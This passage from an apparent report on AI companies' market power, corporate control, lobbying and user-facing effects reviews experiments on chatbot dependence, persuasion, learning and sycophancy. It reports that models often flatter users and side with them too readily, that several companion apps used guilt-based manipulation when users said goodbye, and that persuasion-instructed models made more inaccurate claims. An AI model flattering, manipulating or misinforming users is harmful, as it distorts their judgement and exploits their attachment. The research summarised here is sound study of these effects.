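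Ownership of chips and data centres matters most for foreclosure, because a developer that cannot get computing power cannot compete, however many other developers there are. The figures for accelerators and computing power, which suggest that power is concentrated, are therefore stronger evidence than the low HHI for models, which suggests that it is not. They show who could shut out a rival, but not whether anyone has done so.

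Market shares are less useful for measuring influence over what people believe. By Epoch's count, OpenAI serves around a billion people, and their ChatGPT conversations don't appear in OpenRouter's data. It would be better to measure how many people rely on one company's chatbot and how often they consult another source.

Political influence depends partly on revenue, which pays for lobbying. The arguments about coups and compounding leads also depend on how much better a company's best internal model is than anything its rivals or the government can use. Public test scores cannot measure that difference. METR's study comes closer, but it covers only Anthropic. METR would need similar access to OpenAI, Google and the leading Chinese developers to find out whether Anthropic is pulling ahead of them, because their research may be speeding up as well.

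## What filings and public records show about control and lobbying

Market data show which companies have the most chips and customers, but not who controls them. In most companies, shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive, so control depends largely on who chooses the directors. A company must disclose who chooses them when it first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO). Lobbying reports and campaign-finance filings show part of what the companies spend to influence government.

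### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed for its IPO on 26 October, describes two special shares that divide control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on other shareholder matters. Neither share carries any right to profits. Buyers of ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9 percent of the vote, so they can't outvote the founders when the founders agree.

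Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders' share determines the other three. But the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate for one of its four seats and let Anthropic's employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The trust and the founders can therefore count on three seats each, and employees may decide the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

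The trust did not have a working majority on Anthropic's board when the company filed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post about the rules before the IPO, lists six sitting directors, three of them chosen by the trust, and says that the chief executive could break ties. The trust could have gained a working majority by filling the empty seat.

The board can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but he could remain a director because the founders' share decides three seats. Using that share requires a majority of the founders, which is four while all seven remain. If they can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for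 90 days. Issuing more stock does not dilute the share.

The founders' voting power barely depends on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg also reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The seven founders therefore own about 10 percent. If they give away 80 percent of their holdings, as they have pledged, they will own about 2 percent and still cast 50.1 percent of the general vote.

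The trust's share does not expire. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Before the IPO, the trust's governing agreement was private, so outsiders could not tell how shareholders might dissolve the trust.

The trust's power also depends on how willing its trustees are to use it. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank CNAS. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). He also found no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model. According to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management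 or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, but their shares have no votes on general matters. Their influence is more likely to come from contracts. Anthropic has made roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, and about $70.7 billion falls due within a year. Zinner notes that contracts with suppliers govern when Anthropic can draw on the suppliers' financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. He found no evidence that a supplier had used these terms to pressure the company.

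### OpenAI after its restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its restructuring in October 2025 left a nonprofit formally in charge. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At the restructuring, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the business, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Bracy (2026) writes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold its entire stake, because that control comes from a special share.

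Other shareholders have some power over the directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition critical of the change, reports that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, though investors outside the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in twelve months. With the original stakes, about nine-tenths of the shares outside the Foundation would have to support a removal that the Foundation opposed, and Microsoft alone could block it. The Foundation, not the investors, would choose any replacements.

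The coalition's larger concern is that the two boards have almost the same members. A Foundation director who thinks the company is taking too many risks would often have to discipline a board they also sit on. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let the restructuring proceed. One, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), was that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on the company's board. The first such director was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined on similar terms in September 2026, weeks before the deadline.

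Kolter's committee can halt the release of a model even when it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Frazier found no equally explicit power at Anthropic. OpenAI's directors must also consider only the company's mission on safety and security questions. However, Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough. The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth, because it will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The coalition fears this could bias decisions toward speed.

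OpenAI's history shows the risk of relying on formal powers alone. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back within four days, while most of the directors who had voted against him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. The board had a clear legal right to remove him, but it did not have the same control over the company's staff and money.

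Because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general provide an outside check on it. Senior executives must be available to meet with their offices at least every quarter, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before any transaction that narrows the Foundation's rights. OpenAI could soon have public investors as well. *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reported in June that the company had begun the process of listing its shares.

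### Founder control at Meta, Google and SpaceXAI

Anthropic's structure is new, but founders of technology companies have long kept control through supervoting shares, which carry more votes than the shares the public buys. If a founder owns a fraction f of a company and each of those shares has ten votes while everyone else's has one, then:

founder's share of votes = 10f ÷ (10f + 1 − f)

A founder whose shares each carry ten times as many votes as anyone else's needs just over 1/11 of the company's shares, or about 9.1 percent, for a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than 50 percent of Meta's votes with less than 15 percent of its shares, according to Weinberg, a reporter at The Information.

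Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, although neither runs it. Elon Musk has a majority of the votes at SpaceX, which owns the AI business SpaceXAI and gave him supervoting shares before its IPO in June 2026.

| Company | Who elects the board | Who could remove the chief executive | What could end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
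| Anthropic | The trust (four seats) and the founders' share (three) | The board | Too few founders remaining would end the founders' share; the trust's has no expiry date |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board, whose members the Foundation can replace | A change to the Foundation's special rights, after notice to the attorneys general |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board formally, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | Zuckerberg selling enough supervoting shares |
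| Google | Page and Brin, if they agree | Alphabet's board | Page and Brin selling enough supervoting shares |
| SpaceXAI | Musk | SpaceX's board formally, but Musk can replace its members | Musk selling enough supervoting shares |

On paper, Altman and Amodei are easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk. Neither Meta nor SpaceX has a body like Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. But Anthropic's founders don't have to keep a minimum stake in the company, whereas Zuckerberg would eventually lose his majority if he kept selling shares.

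The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the founders' extra votes as a way to insulate Anthropic's leaders from shareholders. Such insulation could make AI companies more responsible, because founders could delay a profitable model without fearing that investors would replace them, but it could also protect founders who released a dangerous one. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter in which technology companies with several classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, though share prices don't measure harm to anyone other than investors.

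### Lobbying and election spending

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million, up from about $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively in 2024. These sums are still small for companies of this size. OpenAI, for example, spent about two cents on federal lobbying for every $100 of its 2025 revenue.

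These totals are a poor measure of lobbying on AI. Meta's total covers all its federal lobbying, including on rules about privacy and children's use of social media. The federal reports also exclude grants to think tanks and universities, as well as lobbying in the states, where legislators have passed much of the country's AI law.

Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light national rules in place of state ones, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The group's main backers include the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was more than six times what it spent on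 federal lobbying in all of 2025. The New York Times reported the same month that Meta was putting $65 million into state races.

These figures cover money that groups had raised or committed by early 2026, so they are not totals for the whole election campaign. They show that AI companies and their leaders are funding opposite sides of the debate over regulation, with considerably more money going to the side that wants less of it.

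Spending does not prove influence, because donors often support politicians who already agree with them and companies spend most when they expect to lose. Two policy decisions in 2025 also leave it unclear how much lobbying mattered. In July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although large technology companies had lobbied for the ban. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws, which gave those companies part of what they had wanted.

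Drafts and correspondence are better evidence than lobbying totals, because a researcher can compare what a company asked for with what it got. In 2023 Time magazine obtained documents showing that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose AI systems as inherently high-risk. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved that year did not, though Microsoft and Google had made similar requests. OpenAI's leaders were publicly calling for regulation at the time.

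### The Anthropic bill that Politico published

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require a licence for the external evaluators who test models. The government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

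Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Their criticism has some merit, because a developer may be able to choose a lenient evaluator if evaluators need no licence. Officials would also have to prove imminent catastrophe when they have the least evidence, a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

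The leaked text is weaker than readers of Amodei's policy essay would probably expect. It gives officials the power to block releases, as the essay recommends, but they could seldom use it.

Anthropic may also have wanted a judge involved because it feared that an administration would use a power to block models as a political weapon. That fear would be reasonable, since by October the US government had excluded the company from contracts and ordered two of its models offline. The text is consistent with that fear and with a wish for weak regulation, and Anthropic may have had both.

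### Is this regulatory capture?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture at the expense of start-ups. His charge is that Anthropic wants rules too burdensome for small rivals to comply with. The safety advocates who criticised the leaked bill have nearly the opposite worry, that its rules would barely restrain Anthropic. Either kind of law would serve the company's interests.

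If Sacks is right, Anthropic should favour rules that cost small developers a lot relative to their size. But Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties fall on Anthropic and spare most start-ups. The provision on evaluators in the leaked bill doesn't fit Sacks's charge well either, because a licensing system would probably have made testing more expensive for everyone.

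The other charge, that Anthropic wants rules it can easily live with, has better support, because the bill's power to block releases is narrower than the one Amodei describes in public. But a company that sincerely wanted regulation might also circulate a modest bill because it thought nothing stronger could pass. Accepting amendments that strengthened the government's powers would suggest that Anthropic was being politically cautious, while withdrawing its support in response to them would suggest self-interest.

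Whether a company will accept a disadvantage alone is another possible test of its sincerity, but a less reliable one than it seems. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A company that used safety talk as marketing would behave this way, and so would a sincere company in the race models of Fudenberg and Koh, where a developer may prefer mutual restraint but lose by stopping alone.

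Motives may also matter less than critics on either side assume. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, both supported laws that stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. A safety rule can be both good policy and good business for the company that proposes it. The more useful questions are whether the rule binds its sponsor, how much it costs smaller rivals, and who can change it later.

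Under OpenAI's restructuring, its directors must put the mission first on safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain criticizes this duty for not explicitly covering lobbying. The company could therefore oppose a safety law for commercial reasons without clearly breaking its agreement with the attorneys general.

The records so far indicate that AI companies are trying to shape the rules in their favour, as most industries do, but not that they have succeeded. A bill that has not passed can't be evidence of regulatory capture.

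### What governments have done to the companies

In February 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, after the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, identifies two legal bases for the designation, one in defence procurement law and one in federal rules on information technology security.

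Anthropic sued on 9 March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under separate authority. The company could therefore resist the order, though only through the courts.

Grogan sees the exclusion as part of a broader shift in which governments take control of strategic technology from private firms. He argues that open-weight models will help them do so, because a government that has its own copy of a model doesn't depend on a vendor's policies. His related claim that the companies building such models have lost their commercial advantage has held up poorly. Anthropic kept growing despite its exclusion from government work. It had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and kept about $117 billion from its IPO and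 the accompanying private share sale, according to Zinner.

The US government punished Anthropic for trying to limit government use of its models. This is strong evidence that AI companies do not already dominate the government, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who fears concentrated power in general. A developer with less money or fewer private customers might have given in.

The government could also exclude Anthropic because it had alternatives. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the decision. If only one company had been able to supply a model good enough for military use, officials would have had to choose between accepting the company's terms and using the law to take control of it.

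## Experiments on how AI systems affect their users

Besides lobbying governments, AI companies influence users directly through how their products behave. Researchers can test how much of this influence depends on the developer's choices by randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot.

### Emotional dependence and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

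None of the assigned differences had a significant effect. Fang and colleagues reported some effects of voice and topic in the first version of the paper, but not in the revised version. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they got. That could mean that heavy use makes people lonelier, or that lonely people use chatbots more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

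A larger trial did find that a model's design changes how it affects users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team, partly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 and adjusted its internal calculations to make it act more or less eager for a relationship. The setting ran from −1, which made the model cold and formal, through 0, which left its behavior unchanged, to +1, which made it tell jokes, profess emotions and claim experiences it had never had.

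Participants rated their experience on scales from 0 to 100. They found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future.

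Kirk and colleagues focused on people who wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. About 23 percent of participants showed it. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, roughly one more person developed the pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, there was one more for every 11 people.

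The effects, including attachment, peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5, and people liked the most extreme version less. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of 0.28, so ordinary commercial chatbots were already fairly close to the point of greatest attachment.

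Over the month of conversations, the warmer design had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) A separate group talked to the AI only once. Compared with that group, people who discussed politics for a month were doing better and people who discussed their feelings were doing about the same. This suggests that the difference arose more because the emotional conversations did not help than because they did harm, although the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random.

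Other trials have compared chatbots with other activities. In one, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-year university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. PsyPost, however, reports that the companion app Replika eased its users' loneliness. Both results could be right, since a lonely person may feel better after using an app but would have felt even better after texting a classmate.

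Companion chatbots are not necessarily more addictive than other pastimes. Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 21-day trial in which some of the 183 participants chatted with an AI companion and others played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks after the trial found that the word games were more habit-forming.

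Some companies nevertheless design their products to retain users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also summarises an audit of six companion apps. When a user tried to say goodbye, five of the apps used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at what they would miss. These tactics significantly increased engagement, even among people from the general population. A developer could remove these messages without making the app less capable, so this is unusually clear evidence of a harmful design choice.

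### Flattery and judgement

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It drew wide attention in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) measured it in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

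Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Half got a version that endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and half got one that disapproved. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

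In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. Neither giving the reply a warm tone nor labelling it as coming from an AI significantly changed these effects. In their letters to the other person, three-quarters of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read flattery.

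These experiments had no neutral version of the AI. If one chatbot tells people they were right and another tells them they were wrong, the difference between the two groups could come from either chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI, for three weeks. They made the neutral version by having a second AI delete any praise or agreement from the replies. Participants with an AI discussed 12 personal problems with it, on topics the researchers chose because flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

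The effects were small. People with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version. They also became almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as before, were no less humble about their own opinions, and felt no less understood by others. In a separate test with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot making people more willing to apologise.

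The strongest evidence against the worry about flattery comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave about 1,500 Americans a series of decisions drawn from a set of 30, including how to invest money, estimate a tax bill and divide $3 with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

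Suppose that people who lean toward generosity give the stranger $2 on average and the others give $1. If flattery makes people more extreme, a chatbot should widen that $1 gap. Across the 30 decisions, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, even though 62 percent of the arguments it raised favoured the user's leaning. The other 38 percent apparently made people reconsider. Of the 249 experts the researchers had asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the gap to grow. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

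However, the more flattering chatbot narrowed the gap less, leaving its users about as divided as people who had decided alone. A developer could therefore remove most of the benefit of advice by changing a few lines of instructions. Flattery may also do more damage when the user controls what information comes up. Conlon and Schwardmann cite work by Batista and Griffiths suggesting that, in a classic puzzle about guessing a hidden rule, AI can increase confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that one is right.

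Whether companies have a commercial reason to make their AI flatter users depends on whether users prefer flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the flattering AI more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 55 percent chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them. But participants in the trial by Conlon and Schwardmann found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

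These results are compatible if people like about as much flattery as they already get. In that case, companies have little reason to make their chatbots more or less flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models and found similar levels of flattery on average, with no clear rise over time.

### Political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults to measure how well AI can change political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had instructed each model to argue for a particular side. The statements covered 707 issues and included both left-wing and right-wing positions.

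Conversations with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. In tests with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then worked out what makes a model more persuasive. In the table, "post-training" means the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of data.

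| Change | Added shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| A system that picks the most persuasive of several replies, used with open-weight models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| The same reply-picking system, used with companies' own finished models | 0.6 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

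Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given that much of the public worry about AI propaganda concerns messages tailored to each voter. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling models to present evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, and worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to people's moral values.

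Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinion by about 16 points, or 26 points among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones.

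These results suggest that persuasive AI could concentrate power in AI companies or spread it more widely. OpenAI made GPT-4o much more persuasive through post-training that outsiders cannot inspect, and a company could use similar methods on purpose. But Hackenburg and colleagues also used the reply-picking system to make a small open-weight model, which can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If that holds for newer models, many political groups will have access to persuasive AI, as will the largest companies. The companies would still have the advantage of an audience that already talks to their chatbots every day.

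The experiments show what models can do when instructed, but they are not evidence that any company has given a commercial chatbot such an instruction. The conditions were also favourable, since participants had agreed to take part in a paid study and nobody argued the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political discussion with an AI in ordinary life.

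### Learning with and without safeguards

A chatbot that answers every question can make schoolwork easier without teaching much. Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand students in high-school mathematics classes. Some students practised with GPT Base, a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions intended to protect learning, and a third group had no AI. Both tutors ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The sessions covered about 15 percent of the year's material in each of three grades.

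*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that during practice, students with GPT Base did 48 percent better than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor did 127 percent better. On an exam after the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base did 17 percent worse than those who had never had AI. These are relative changes, so if students without AI solved 30 of 100 practice problems, the GPT Base group would solve about 44 and the GPT Tutor group about 68. If students without AI scored 60 on the exam, the GPT Base group would score about 50.

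Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, describes the unrestricted tutor as a crutch. Students who used GPT Tutor showed no such decline, according to Live in the Future. Its safeguards prevented a loss, but these students showed no gain in the exam even though they had done more than twice as well in practice.

The harmful design was easier to fix here than for the other three effects. The two tutors used the same model and had different instructions, which a school or a software company can write as easily as OpenAI can. But a student who wants the answer can open an ordinary chatbot instead. A safeguard in one product therefore protects only the students who use it, unless the developers of the popular chatbots adopt something similar.

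The trial covered one subject and tested a model that is several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes in mathematics, so students would probably copy fewer wrong answers. But copying a correct answer doesn't teach much either, and students might copy more from a more reliable tutor. The pattern may also extend beyond school, since Conlon and Schwardmann cite research from 2025 in which AI raised productivity in the short run at the expense of longer-run gains.

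### Why a month of volunteers is not years of use

Apart from the lessons in the schools, none of these experiments exposed people to AI for more than about a month. Effects could grow or fade with time. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more attached to the AI as they enjoyed it less, and nobody knows which change would matter more after two years. Conlon and Schwardmann provide a little reassuring evidence. They found that chatbots narrowed differences in opinion more among people who already used AI every week. But those people chose to use AI, and may have been better at judging its advice from the start.

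Longer studies have to follow people who decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, because researchers can't easily make people use or avoid one for a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 answered, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The study linked sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. It corrected statistically for dropouts, but no correction can fully show how the missing 743 were doing. 404 Media reports a similar link between chatbot use and loneliness in a study that questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. Neither study can establish whether the chatbot use came before or after these problems.

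Volunteers also differ from the people most at risk. Most of these participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In Conlon and Schwardmann's sample, 59 percent had a university degree, compared with 34 percent of American adults. Participants talked about assigned topics for a few minutes at a time, whereas someone in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours at night. Ethics boards would rightly stop a trial that exposed suicidal people to a manipulative chatbot.

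Even a perfectly representative trial would probably miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot triggers a mental-health crisis in one of every 10,000 users. A trial with 2,000 people would have an 82 percent chance of seeing no cases, but there would be 100,000 among a billion users. Companies' own usage records are a better place to look for such crises.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue, perhaps correctly, that a slight fall in social satisfaction could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users. But the effect on society can't be calculated by multiplying the effect on one person by the number of users. If everyone's friends began to confide in chatbots, people who never used one would also have fewer conversations, and a trial would not detect this loss because it would affect both groups. Effects can also cancel out. If two parties had equally persuasive chatbots, the election result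 might barely change, and teachers can change their exams once they know that students practise with AI.

Models change faster than researchers can test them. The newest model in any of these trials was GPT-5.2, and most participants talked to GPT-4o or an older model. The sizes of the effects may therefore be out of date. The finding that instructions and training can change those sizes is more likely to last, because developers still use both to shape their models.

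These trials varied a chatbot's design but not how quickly a company released it, so they can't show that haste causes harm. Companies often train models on the ratings people give after a single conversation, when a relationship-seeking AI is most appealing. The trials suggest that a hasty developer would miss what happens later, because it takes weeks of testing to find that users stay attached after the appeal fades. When the best open-weight model is only about three months behind, a four-week trial would use up about a third of the leader's advantage.

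## Usage data, labour statistics and surveys on fast adoption

Company usage figures, payroll records and opinion surveys cover the hundreds of millions of people who adopt AI on their own rather than as part of a trial.

### How fast people took up chatbots

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, a year after its launch, and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Sam Altman's keynote, as reported in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI reported 900 million in late February 2026, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's "collective" weekly users at 1.2 billion in September.

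CTV News reports that OpenAI passed a billion active users less than four years after ChatGPT launched. Facebook, which launched in 2004, took more than eight years to reach a billion monthly users. The comparison slightly favours ChatGPT, because the number of people online grew from under one billion in 2004 to over five billion in 2022. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites research finding that chatbots have spread faster among workers than any earlier technology.

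The European Union, by comparison, took about three years to turn a 2021 proposal into its AI Act. During that time, ChatGPT launched and reached 100 million weekly users.

Growth has slowed in percentage terms. The number of weekly users doubled about every eight months between late 2023 and October 2025, then rose by half in the following year. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target date, and CTV News mentions stronger competition. The rise to 1.2 billion over the next two months is hard to interpret because that figure is "collective" and may include people who use OpenAI's other products.

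Weekly user totals count everyone who uses a chatbot at least once in a week. Someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as someone who talks to the chatbot every night, so the totals can't show how many people depend on it.

### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the weekly rates at which users show signs of serious distress. The Australian Psychological Society converted two of the rates into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The table also converts the third rate and shows how many people all three would represent among 1.2 billion users if the rates had not changed.

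| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. OpenAI also warns that its detection system flags some people wrongly. Suppose 0.05 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80 percent of them but also flags 0.03 percent of everyone else. It would flag 0.07 percent of users, the rate OpenAI published, and more than four in ten of those would be false alarms. The true rate could also be higher than the published one if the system misses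 many cases.

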